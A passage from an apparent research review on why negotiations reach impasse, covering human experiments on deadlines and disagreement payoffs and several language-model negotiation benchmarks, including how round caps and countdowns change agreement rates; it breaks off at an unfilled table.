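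The effect of time pressure can change direction within one experiment. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, used a task modelled on the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both do worst if neither does. Time pressure made people who negotiated for themselves less competitive, and more of them agreed, but it made people who represented a group more competitive, and more of them ended in impasse. Representatives may find it hard to explain a hurried concession to their group.

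Waiting can also make a deal more attractive. *When Waiting Pays*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes three experiments in which people bargained over everyday goods like mugs and USB drives. An unexpected delay consistently made them more likely to buy, perhaps because they had already put in time and effort. The 45-second delays described earlier had the opposite effect, perhaps because they added to the time pressure.

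### Telling the other side about a deadline

A final deadline ends the talks for both parties, even if only one of them knows about it. If a seller has to leave at noon and doesn't tell the buyer, the buyer may save concessions for the afternoon, after the seller has gone. Telling the buyer gives both of them a reason to make concessions sooner. Many negotiators still keep such deadlines secret because they fear looking weak. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, regards this as a mistake, in which people focus on how the deadline affects them and overlook its effect on the other side.

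An experiment reported in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, by contrast, any sign that an agent's deadline is near encourages the other agent to wait.

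The evidence calls for some caution. Gino and Moore (2008) gave the same advice in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, and Moore stated in a 2024 note on the paper that Gino had run the study and collected and analysed the data. He wrote the note for a project in which Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from. They began the project after other researchers questioned the data in several of her papers. Moore makes no allegation about this study in the note, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

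Correcting people's view of a deadline may not change the impasse rate. In *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, researchers reduced this one-sided focus in some pairs before they bargained under a tight deadline. This brought the two sides' reservation values closer together but had no effect on impasses or prices.

### No general correction for the horizon

The experiments with people do not provide a formula for converting an impasse rate under a short limit into the rate under a longer one. Suppose 10% of negotiations fail under a short limit. If the longer limit had the same proportional effect as the move from 90 seconds to ten minutes in the department-head experiment, the rate would fall to about 1.4%. The effect of going from three attempts to five in *Concession Bargaining* would raise it to about 21%, and the effect in *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining* without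 the stopping rule would leave it at 10%. To find the effect in a given task, a researcher has to vary only the limit in that task.

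## How disagreement payoffs and the room for a deal change the impasse rate

A person who turns down 40 points out of 100 loses 40 if the alternative is worth nothing, but gains 5 if it is worth 45. The two refusals look identical in a transcript, and each counts as one impasse.

### What the parties stand to gain

The surplus is the total amount two parties can gain by agreeing. If they are dividing a pie *P* and their disagreement payoffs are *d₁* and *d₂*, the surplus is

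*S* = *P* − *d₁* − *d₂*

With a pie of 100 and disagreement payoffs of zero, the surplus from a deal is 100 points. With payoffs of 45 each, the surplus is 10, and the bargaining zone contains only divisions that give each party between 45 and 55. With payoffs of 55 each, the surplus is −10, so the zone is empty and both do better without a deal. In a sale, the surplus is the buyer's reservation value minus the seller's, which was $30 for the bicycle.

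When the surplus is small, a party loses little by walking away. According to *PieArena* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language models, a party who is indifferent between a deal and no deal may rationally walk away because of risk, effort or reputation. A party with only a point or two to gain could reasonably do the same.

Unequal disagreement payoffs, like the 175 and 25 points in *Concession Bargaining*, can also delay agreement. In the linear model, two parties who open at 80 and concede 3 points a round agree in round 10. Suppose instead that one has a disagreement payoff of 60 and the other 20. The first party should stop at 60, which it reaches in round 7, so they can agree only when the second comes down to 40. That takes until round 14, so the pair fails under a cap of 12. The first party looks rigid because it does not move in the last five rounds before the cap, even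 though it is refusing only terms that are worse for it than no deal.

### How people respond to their alternatives

Standard bargaining theory predicts that each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. With disagreement payoffs of 60 and 20, the parties should split the 100 points into 70 and 30. If one party's disagreement payoff rises by 10, its share should rise by 5.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave participants random disagreement payoffs that both sides could see, and found that participants responded to them about half as much as the theory predicts. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff could explain the weak response, but risk aversion could not.

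One possible objection is that people ignore an advantage they got by luck. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) addressed this in a later experiment by having 176 participants earn their disagreement payoffs. They spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, for 15 pence each, and then bargained in pairs over £10. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings and so earned more. In some sessions, each player made a single demand without seeing the other's. In the rest, pairs had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked, but no messages.

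In about a quarter of the pairs, one player had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. This cut equal splits from 42% of agreements to 8% with free proposals, and from 54% to 5% with single demands. The table shows how strongly demands responded to the disagreement payoffs, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | Equal split worth accepting for both | Equal split worse than no deal for one |
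|---|---|---|
| Single demands | 27% | 70% |
| Two minutes of free proposals | 67% | 82% |

Only the 82% figure is statistically compatible with a full response. People seem to rely on the equal split when it leaves neither side worse off than no deal, and to use their bargaining position more fully when it would leave one side worse off.

Unequal disagreement payoffs make it harder to say who is being rigid. Suppose two people divide 100 points, with disagreement payoffs of 45 and 5. If the weaker party asks for half, they would take 45 of the 50 points of surplus, even though the request sounds moderate. If the stronger party refuses, an observer could blame either of them for the impasse.

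Impasse rates were 38% with single demands and 20% with free proposals. Players who make a single demand have no chance to concede, so the higher rate cannot measure their unwillingness to concede.

People can also accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. Anbarci and Feltovich report that Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) found many equal splits in an experiment where one person could have had around 80% of the money without a deal. The participants bargained face to face and signed a record together, which may have made it awkward to refuse. An agreement rate counts these deals as successes.

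### Larger pies and private information

*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that the surplus affects impasses. In its experiment, 110 participants each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In every round, the computer drew an amount between $1 and $6 for two players to split and showed it to only one of them. The players then had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's payment by moving markers on a screen. They had a deal if their positions matched for 1.5 seconds, and otherwise both got nothing.

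Impasses became much rarer as the pie grew:

| Pie | Observed impasse rate | Prediction with equal splits | Prediction with efficient bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 71% | 60% |
| $2 | 52% | 57% | 40% |
| $3 | 46% | 43% | 20% |
| $4 | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| $5 | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The same people under the same time limit reached an impasse in 19% to 58% of rounds, depending on the amount they had to divide. The computer chose that amount at random, so differences in personality cannot explain this threefold range.

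The predictions are based on the informed player's incentive to understate the pie. Suppose pairs always agreed and split the apparent pie equally. A player with $6 could then act as if it were $5, hand over $2.50 and keep $3.50 instead of $3. To remove this incentive, smaller pies must carry a higher risk of impasse. If pairs with $5 fail one time in seven, a player who pretends keeps $3.50 with probability 6/7, which averages $3, the same as being honest. Applying the same condition to each smaller pie gives the equal-split column. The last column assumes that players avoid impasses wherever the incentives allow, which limits the uninformed player to $2 even when the pie is larger.

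Neither version of the theory fits exactly, and impasses over large pies were more common than either predicts. But the theory explains why some impasses may be unavoidable even when every pie is worth dividing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses different rules, which lead to a stricter standard. It compares language models in supply-chain negotiations with a theoretical benchmark in which rational parties always agree within two rounds if they have anything to gain. Any impasse in a feasible episode is therefore a failure by that benchmark, although the earlier theory expects some.

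Camerer and colleagues also tested whether behaviour early in a round predicts an impasse. They gave a statistical model 34 features of the bargaining, such as the gap between the two positions and the time since a player last moved. They tested it on each of their eight sessions after training it on the other seven. After the first two seconds, these features predicted impasses about as well as the size of the pie did. Combining the two worked better than pie size alone.

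An impasse was more likely when the gap was wide, and a deal was more likely when the informed player made a high offer or changed position many times. Some of this behaviour reflects the size of the pie, since an informed player with $1 cannot offer $2. A researcher who treated every low offer as rigidity would partly be measuring how much money was available. Predictions improved when pie size and behaviour were combined, which suggests that behaviour also carries information beyond the pie, although Camerer and colleagues caution that these patterns don't establish causes.

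A disposition that causes impasses when the surplus is small may cause none when it is large. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, people did an easy or a hard task before bargaining. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one. The easy-task group's failure rate was very high when the surplus was small, but every pair agreed when the surplus was large, and most split it equally.

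### Feasible and infeasible episodes in AI tasks

Many AI negotiation tasks set the disagreement payoff to zero. If the models are dividing a fixed sum, any positive share is then better than an impasse. In a price negotiation, designers often measure each party's gains from its reservation value, so a payoff of zero only makes an impasse as good as trading at that value. The surplus can still be large, small or negative.

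TERMS-Bench uses the second arrangement. Zhang and colleagues tested each of their 13 language models on 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of three bargaining situations and six types of counterpart. Two of the situations have a bargaining zone, and in one of these the counterpart is more urgent than usual. The third has no zone. Every model faced the same reservation values and random draws. Fixed formulas choose the counterpart's prices and decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. Differences in impasse rates therefore come from the tested models, which is harder to establish when two language models negotiate.

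In the 600 infeasible episodes, a perfect impasse rate is 100%. Twelve of the 13 models achieved it, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal it should have avoided. In the 1,200 feasible episodes, all models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time.

Pooling feasible and infeasible episodes would hide most of the difference between a good and a bad negotiator. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to reach a deal in 0.7% of feasible episodes and GPT-4o-mini in 47.8%, a ratio of nearly 70 to 1. Over all 1,800 episodes, their impasse rates would be about 34% and 65%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1.

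A model can score perfectly on infeasible episodes by making offers until the rounds run out, so a perfect score doesn't show that it understood the situation. Zhang and colleagues record how each episode ended and measure how often a model explicitly recognised that no deal was possible and rejected. The models varied in this and in how well they kept to their own limits. GLM-5.1, for example, sometimes offered prices worse than its reservation value in these episodes, though none led to a deal.

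### Agreement rate times surplus

Zhang and colleagues split a model's performance in feasible episodes into two factors:

average share of the surplus = agreement rate × average share of the surplus when it agrees

An impasse counts as zero in the average. The table below shows the impasse rate and both averages for four models and the rule-based agent that concedes 1% at a time.

| Agent | Impasse rate, feasible episodes | Share of surplus when it agrees | Average share, impasses included |
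|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.9% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.1% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed 1% concession | 7.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro almost always reached a deal, yet it earned much less than GLM-5.1, which failed to reach one about 5% of the time. GLM-5.1 might avoid its remaining impasses by conceding more, but if this lowered its average share of a deal from 72.1% to below 68.6%, it would earn less overall. Its slightly higher impasse rate could therefore result from a good strategy.

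The frontier models in this test agreed at close to the maximum rate, so their agreement rates barely differed. They differed much more in how much surplus they captured and how well they judged the counterpart. All of them captured less surplus when the counterpart's language gave reliable clues to its attitude, apparently because friendly wording led them to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining.

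GPT-4o-mini's impasses don't look like rigidity alone either. Telling it the counterpart's reservation value, urgency and attitude hardly improved its results, which suggests it had trouble acting on the information. In a version of the benchmark with business costs and profits, it walked away from 66% of negotiations, but about a third of the deals it made lost money. If it were only stubborn, it would refuse too many good deals but wouldn't accept so many bad ones.

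The room for a deal also affects these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for 11 models with prices based on real Amazon products, which made the bargaining zone about ten times narrower relative to the range of possible prices. The models ranked similarly, but the stronger ones tended to capture a larger share of the surplus than before, and the weaker ones a smaller one.

### How large a threat the deadline is

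A party that misses the deadline loses only the difference between the deal it could have had and its disagreement payoff. If two parties could split 100 points equally but miss the deadline, each loses 50 points when its disagreement payoff is zero, but only 5 when that payoff is 45.

This changes how much confidence a party needs before it holds out. Suppose it has a final offer of 50 and could demand 54 instead, with no time for another attempt if the other side refuses. If it cares only about its average payoff, it should hold out when its chance of success is higher than

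(50 − *d*) / (54 − *d*)

where *d* is its disagreement payoff. With *d* at zero, it needs to be at least 93% sure. With *d* at 45, 56% is enough. A cautious negotiator might therefore accept the offer in one task and refuse it in the other, without becoming any more stubborn.

Fanning's model, in which flexible parties imitate obstinate ones, gives a similar result for the impasse rate. In the simplified case where both parties demand a share *a* of a dollar and obstinate types are very rare, the impasse rate was 2*a* − 1. If each party also has a disagreement payoff *d*, lower than what it would get by conceding, the rate becomes

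(2*a* − 1) / (1 − 2*d*)

The impasse rate is the amount by which the two demands exceed the dollar, divided by the surplus, which is the dollar minus both disagreement payoffs. When both parties demand 60 cents, 20% of negotiations fail if the disagreement payoffs are zero, and 50% fail if they are 30 cents each. Higher disagreement payoffs leave each party with less to lose at the deadline, so each concedes more slowly. This example holds the demands fixed, but real negotiators might ask for less when the surplus is small.

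People with good alternatives may also stop trying before time runs out. In Anbarci and Feltovich's two-minute sessions, the disagreement payoffs averaged 43% and 26% of the money, leaving a surplus of about 31%. Of the players who failed to agree, 66% made no proposal in the last 30 seconds and 81% made none in the last 15. Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that time pressure was a secondary concern for most of these players. Some may have been waiting for an answer to an earlier proposal, but many probably would not have agreed even if they had been given a third minute.

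More time cannot produce a sensible deal in an infeasible episode. In feasible episodes, a short limit can raise the impasse rate more when the surplus is small. More than half the deals in the experiment by Camerer and colleagues came in the last two seconds, and deals over large pies generally came sooner. Stopping every round a little early, without warning, would therefore have prevented a larger share of the deals over small pies.

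The simulated counterpart in TERMS-Bench decides whether to accept an offer using a formula that combines time and surplus. It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value. Otherwise, it is more likely to accept if the offer is generous, if the counterpart is urgent, or if few rounds remain. For example, an offer might give a neutral counterpart of medium urgency a gain equal to a tenth of the price range. Under the benchmark's default settings, and ignoring the counterpart's reactions to earlier concessions, the chance that it accepts is about 43% in the first of ten rounds and 75% in the last. With a limit of 20 rounds, the chance in round 10 would be only 63%. A longer limit gives a model more chances to agree, but it also makes the counterpart slower to accept.

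## How round caps create impasses in AI negotiation tasks

Language models can keep exchanging messages long after a person would give up, so most researchers cap the number of rounds. Benchmarks differ in the cap they set and in how they score negotiations that reach it.

### From the last round to the results

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries and other cheap goods. In their example, the bargaining zone for a kilogram of rice runs from $1 to $2. The two models each name a price at the same time, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices.

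Suppose the buyer bids $1.49 and the seller asks $1.51 in the sixth and final round. The software finds no deal, so it ends the episode and gives both sides a payoff of zero. An episode in which the buyer bid $1.05 and the seller asked $1.95 in all six rounds would have the same effect on the deal rate and average payoffs, even though the first pair ended only two cents apart.

Researchers may then treat the same episode differently across measures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts a negotiation that reaches the cap as zero when calculating how much of the possible surplus the parties realised, but excludes it when calculating how they divided the surplus.

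In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early benchmark. They counted a game without a trade as a tie, like an even split, and left ties out of the win rate. In one test, they told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent while the two divided $100. It won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was only about $49, much the same as without the instruction. Some games had ended in refusal and others had run out of turns, but the win rate excludes both kinds of failure and the average payoff doesn't distinguish between them.

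### Caps and end rules compared

Three other benchmarks show how much the rules vary. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. *PieArena* uses cases from business-school negotiation courses. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has models play the parties and the mediator in real civil disputes from China.

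NegotiationArena is in the table mainly for historical comparison, since it tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2.

| Benchmark | Cap | What happens at the cap | Are cap hits reported separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues (2024) | 8 or 10 turns | No trade, scored as a tie | No |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 30 rounds | Scored as a rejection | Yes, as a deadlock rate |
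| Chen and colleagues (2025) | 5 rounds by default | The mediator proposes a settlement and the parties vote on it | No |
| *PieArena* (2026) | 6 rounds | Each side gets its disagreement payoff | No, pooled with walk-aways and unverified deals |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) | 10 offers | Both sides get zero | Every impasse is a cap hit |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2026) | 6 rounds | Both sides get zero | No, only a deal rate |

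The numbers in the second column are not directly comparable because the papers define a round differently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts a single offer and the reply to it as a round, so its ten-round cap allows ten offers, five from each side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, both sides make an offer in every round, so its lower cap of six allows twelve offers and gives the parties more chances to move.

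Agents also differ in what they know about the cap. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides' prompts include the ten-round maximum. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the main part of the buyer's prompt gives a budget and a goal but no round limit. The prompts in *Used Car Salesbots?* include the bargaining rules, but the main text does not specify whether these include the cap.

A prompt printed in NegotiationArena limits how many proposals each agent may make, after which the agent can only accept or refuse. The prompt ends with "This is the last round of trading." This probably means the game will not be repeated, but it might lead a model to settle at once.

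### A cap that seldom mattered

A cap has little direct effect if nearly all pairs agree well before it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. In the main set of 2,160, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself. The pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and took 2.98 rounds on average, so only 24 negotiations reached the cap.

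The researchers sorted the models into three tiers by capability. The table gives the results for each tier, with the number of cap hits calculated from the agreement rates.

| Tier | Average rounds | Agreement rate | Cap hits, out of 720 | Deals in which one side accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 96.8% | 23 | 19.2% |

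The flagship models took the longest and always reached agreement. The baseline models were quickest on average, but they accounted for almost all the impasses and nearly all the loss-making deals. The researchers think the flagship models used the extra rounds to search for better terms by making and rejecting proposals. The flagship models' deals realised 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the baseline models.

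How often negotiations reach the cap also depends on other features of the task. In the main experiment, the researchers told agents in the prompts that a deal would lose value with every round of delay. When they removed this penalty in one version of the task, the average length rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no significant change in the surplus realised. Removing written messages, so that agents could exchange only numbers, lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4%. The number of negotiations that hit the same cap therefore roughly tripled, from 24 to about 78.

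### What a tighter cap might do

If better negotiators take longer, a tighter cap could penalise them. The researchers did not test a shorter limit, so this is an inference, but one of their comparisons makes it more plausible. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out for 2.46 rounds on average and earned $931. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini held out for 2.03 rounds and earned $680. Under a very short cap, some of the negotiations in which GPT-5.2 profited by holding out might have been counted as failures.

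Individual models don't all fit this pattern. GPT-4o-mini, a baseline model, took 3.40 rounds on average but realised only 84.6% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 took 2.68 and realised 98.2%. A tighter cap would therefore cut off some poor negotiators too. These agents also knew about the cap, so they might have settled sooner under a tighter one.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a deal was always possible and deal rates ranged from 97.5% to 100%, so the six-round cap rarely prevented one. But a shorter cap could matter, because the models used very different amounts of the available time. When neither side knew the other's reservation value, Claude Opus 4.7 took 4.83 rounds on average to reach a deal and Qwen3.5-9B took 2.29.

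These averages put limits on how many deals came after round four. Let *m* be the average number of rounds and *p* the share of deals made in round five or six. Deals made by round four took at most 4 rounds and the rest at most 6, so

*m* ≤ 4(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, which means *p* ≥ (*m* − 4) / 2

For Claude Opus 4.7, at least 41% of deals must have come after round four. The upper limit works the same way. Every deal took at least 1 round, and the late ones took at least 5, so

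*m* ≥ (1 − *p*) + 5*p*, which means *p* ≤ (*m* − 1) / 4

For Qwen3.5-9B, at most 32% of deals can have come that late.

If the models had behaved the same way under a round cap of four, the impasse rate of Claude Opus 4.7 would have risen from 2.5% to at least 43%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from zero to at most 32%. Two models that had reached agreement almost equally often would then have differed by at least 10 percentage points.

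A cap of four rounds is plausible, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one when they trained a smaller model on the task. The assumption that behaviour would stay the same under that cap is more doubtful. GPT-5.5 took about 4.6 rounds on average but reached a deal in all 320 of its negotiations. It may have been holding out and then settling before the deadline. If so, it could probably do the same under a shorter cap, provided it knew about the cap.

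### Talks that more rounds would not have saved

Some negotiations reach the cap because the agents are stuck. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 rounds, far more than the other benchmarks, and still found deadlocks, which they define as dialogues that reach the limit without an agreement or an explicit rejection. They reviewed the negotiation records by hand and judged most deadlocks to be behavioural. Buyers often kept pushing for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. These pairs would probably have continued the same way if given another 30 rounds.

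This is good evidence that not every cap hit comes from a lack of time. It is weaker evidence of rigidity, because deadlocks were especially common when a weak model was buying on a low budget. The lowest of the experiment's five budget levels was only 80% of the seller's cost. At that level, no price could satisfy both sides, so the buyer was right not to pay what the seller needed, but it should have rejected the offer and left instead of continuing to bargain. To measure how often the cap prevented a deal, one could count the deadlocked pairs that had a feasible price and were still moving closer when the software stopped them.

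As in TERMS-Bench, the infeasible episodes set a minimum impasse rate for agents that make no mistakes, which here is 20%. At the second-lowest budget, the buyer could pay exactly the seller's cost and no more, so there was only one acceptable price and no surplus. Some of the deals were mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in almost 12% of cases as a buyer, and it had an above-average deal rate as a seller, but some of those sales were below cost. o3 was the strongest bargainer overall but had a below-average deal rate at every budget level.

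Changes in behaviour can also raise the impasse rate while the cap stays the same. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to increase its own profit as both buyer and seller. The trained model closed fewer deals when negotiating with itself than the untrained version did. In the worst conditions, the total payoff fell by 14% of the available surplus. A deal in this task realises the whole surplus and an impasse none, so the deal rate must have dropped by about 14 percentage points. The trained model's messages were as bland as before, but its offers moved beyond what the other side could profitably accept. A longer cap might have saved some of these deals, but the training caused the increase in impasses.

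*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) shows that similar deal rates can have different causes. The study tested a buyer whose offers follow a fixed schedule, rising in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget. In single-product markets, the buyer's deal rate was 42.6% with Gemini-1.5-pro as the seller and 36.2% with DeepSeek-v3.2. Talks with Gemini dragged on without a result, whereas DeepSeek quit early. More time might have helped with Gemini, but it would have made no difference once DeepSeek had quit. The two tests used different language models for the buyer, so the small gap between the rates means little.

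A schedule like this can also make the buyer look more or less rigid depending on the number of turns. With a budget of $100 and six offers, the buyer would bid $50, $60, $70 and so on, reaching $90 on the fifth. With eleven offers, it would bid only $70 on the fifth. An observer comparing the first five offers would conclude that the buyer with eleven offers was more stubborn, although both follow the same rule.

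### Experiments that change only the cap

Of the six benchmarks in the table, only the mediation study tests the effect of changing the limit alone. Chen and colleagues varied the number of bargaining turns in 100 of their disputes. More turns slightly improved the success rate and the degree of consensus, but the parties' satisfaction and the risk of a lawsuit stayed about the same.

The success rate in these 100 cases was already 92% with the default of five rounds, so extra turns could have raised it by at most eight percentage points. The task also lacks the hard cut-off found in most benchmarks. If the parties still disagree when time runs out, the mediator writes a final proposal, and the mediation succeeds if they all accept it.

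That last stage seems to matter more than the number of turns. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell from 92% to 61%, a much larger drop than when they removed either of two earlier stages. Telling every party to compete and put its own interests first had a still larger effect, cutting the success rate to 8% in the same 100 cases under the usual limit. The study is evidence that behaviour can matter far more than length, at least in a task with a generous final stage. It does not show what extra turns would do in a task where the software records a failure as soon as the turns run out.

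Other experiments vary episode length but do not isolate its effect on how often negotiations hit the cap. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* used limits of 5 to 9 turns, but none of its five impasses came from running out of turns.

Bianchi and colleagues compared ultimatum games with two and three turns, using GPT-4 for every role. The two-turn game is the standard ultimatum game, played over ten units. In the three-turn game, the second player can make a counter-proposal, which the first player must then accept or refuse. In both games, the player with the last turn must accept the offer or get nothing.

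GPT-4 accepted almost any positive offer in the two-turn game, but in the three-turn game it became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the standard answer to the well-known two-turn game and did not apply it to the unfamiliar version. The extra turn also changed which player made the final decision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Still, a shortage of turns cannot explain why GPT-4 refused more low offers in the longer game.

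## What negotiating models know about the time left

A language model can count the turns in a negotiation because the earlier messages are part of its input. But it has to estimate how much time has passed unless something in the text gives the time, and an agent that doesn't realise the deadline is close may keep bargaining until the software records an impasse.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar gave agents the same deadlines but different information about the time, to test how much that information matters.

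### The hiring task

Two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They negotiate seven issues, including salary, start date, location, vacation and training budget. Each has a private table listing the points it gets for every option. On salary and location, one side's gain is the other's loss, while both want the largest training budget.

Other issues allow a trade. The manager gets 4,000 points for the earliest start date but only 1,200 for giving no vacation. The candidate gets 4,000 for ten days of vacation but only 1,200 for the latest start date. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 2,600 points. If they agree on the earliest start date and ten days of vacation, each gets 4,000.

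Either agent can leave for an outside option worth 4,500 points. According to the point tables, the best package is worth 23,800 points to the two agents combined, so a deal is feasible in every episode and the surplus over their outside options can reach 14,800 points. In each turn, an agent sends a message and can propose a contract. The other agent can accept it, make a counter-proposal or take its outside option.

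The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Time ran down while a model generated its reply, and the software also deducted time for speaking at 150 words a minute. A 100-word message took up 40 seconds of speaking time, so a 240-second negotiation had room for at most 600 words. The prompts explained this rule, but the agents had no clock.

Both groups learned the time limit at the start, and one also saw the remaining time at every turn, in a note such as "137 seconds left". Each group played 100 negotiations under each limit.

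### One model, three impasse rates

Most of the tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its impasse rates were:

| Limit | Limit told once | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 100% | 92% |
| 300 seconds | 99% | 67% |
| 360 seconds | 89% | 44% |
| All three | 96% | 68% |

The countdown raised the agreement rate from 4% (12 of 300) to 32% (97 of 300). With limits of 5 to 9 turns, Sehgal and colleagues found agreement rates of 98% to 100%. A researcher who read impasse rates as rigidity would call the same model almost immovable without the countdown and very compliant under the turn limits.

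The countdown seems to have changed mainly how readily agents accepted offers. The offers themselves hardly differed between the timed groups. First offers were worth an average of 20,088 points to the two sides together without the countdown and 20,046 with it, and final offers were worth 19,476 and 19,454. These joint totals could hide a change in how the points were divided, but for offers worth the same to the recipient, under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were still more than six times as high with the countdown.

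Too few turns does not explain most of the impasses either. Agents without a countdown took 6.7 turns on average, and when negotiations had a turn limit, five turns were enough for a deal in 99% of cases.

However, the turn limits are not a matched control, because an agent with five turns doesn't have to estimate how much time is left, and a long message doesn't reduce the number of turns it has. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a diagnostic. It shows that the model could reach a deal within a few turns, but it does not isolate what went wrong under the time limit.

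The charge for speaking also mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed it, nearly every pair with 360 seconds agreed, with or without a countdown. Without the countdown, the same nominal limit had produced an 89% impasse rate when speaking cost time. They then tried shorter limits:

| Limit, no charge for speaking | Agreement rate, limit told once | Agreement rate, countdown |
|---|---|---|
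| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |

The countdown made little difference when the time limit left hardly any time for a deal or more than enough, but it made a very large difference at limits in between. An experiment with a single time limit could therefore find anything from little effect to a very large one, depending on the limit chosen.

### Urgency cues and reminders

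Another version replaced the countdown with a note at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Agents reached more deals with this note, which contained no number, than with the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at the 360-second limit and over all limits combined.

Agents that saw the exact number of seconds left often failed to act on it, so a lack of information about the time can't be the whole problem. But the urgency note is also an instruction, and it appeared from the first reply onwards, when most of the time was left. It may have raised the agreement rate regardless of how well the model tracked time, much as the instruction to reach a valuable agreement did in the study of American and Taiwanese negotiators.

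In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two further changes. One repeated the original limit at every turn without saying how much of it was left. The other told agents to track the time themselves: estimate the number of words so far, divide by 2.5 to get the seconds used, subtract the result from the limit, and choose a strategy accordingly. After 500 words of a 300-second negotiation, an agent should conclude that 100 seconds remain. (This overstates the time left, because it ignores the seconds spent generating replies.)

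The table gives agreement rates over the three limits, with 300 negotiations behind each figure.

| Model | Change | Limit told once | Countdown | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3% | 23.0% | 6.7% |
| | Told to track time | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0% | 68.0% | 47.3% |
| | Told to track time | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
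| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0% | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| | Told to track time | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Repeating the limit helped two models a little and did not help GPT-5-mini. Forgetting the deadline can therefore explain only a small part of the impasses.

Instructing GPT-5.1-chat-latest to track the time worked better than giving it a countdown, even though its estimates could only be rough. The model could evidently use the clock when told to, but seldom did so unprompted. The instruction also included a direction to base strategy on the estimate, which the countdown lacked, and this may explain part of the instruction's advantage.

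For GPT-5-mini, the small drop in the table could be chance, but a rerun without the charge for speaking showed clear harm. Agents told to track time agreed in 21%, 52% and 60% of negotiations at the three limits, compared with 98%, 98% and 95% for agents told the limit only once. The clock ran while the agents reasoned, so the extra calculation may have left less time to negotiate, but Sehgal and colleagues did not establish the cause.

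The follow-ups needed fresh baselines because the model behind a name can change. With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest agreed 32% of the time in the original experiment but only 23% to 24% in May. The researchers left out Qwen3-8B, a small open model, because its original hosting service no longer offered it and a replacement did not reproduce the earlier results. Impasse rates from different months may therefore differ even if the model's name and the task stay the same.

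### Long messages and long reasoning

Sehgal and colleagues ran the original comparison on ten model configurations. "Reasoning" means text that a model generates for itself before it replies, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The last three columns are averages for the group that was told the limit only once.

| Model | Agreement, limit told once | Agreement, countdown | Turns | Words per message | Reasoning tokens per message |
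|---|---|---|---|---|---|
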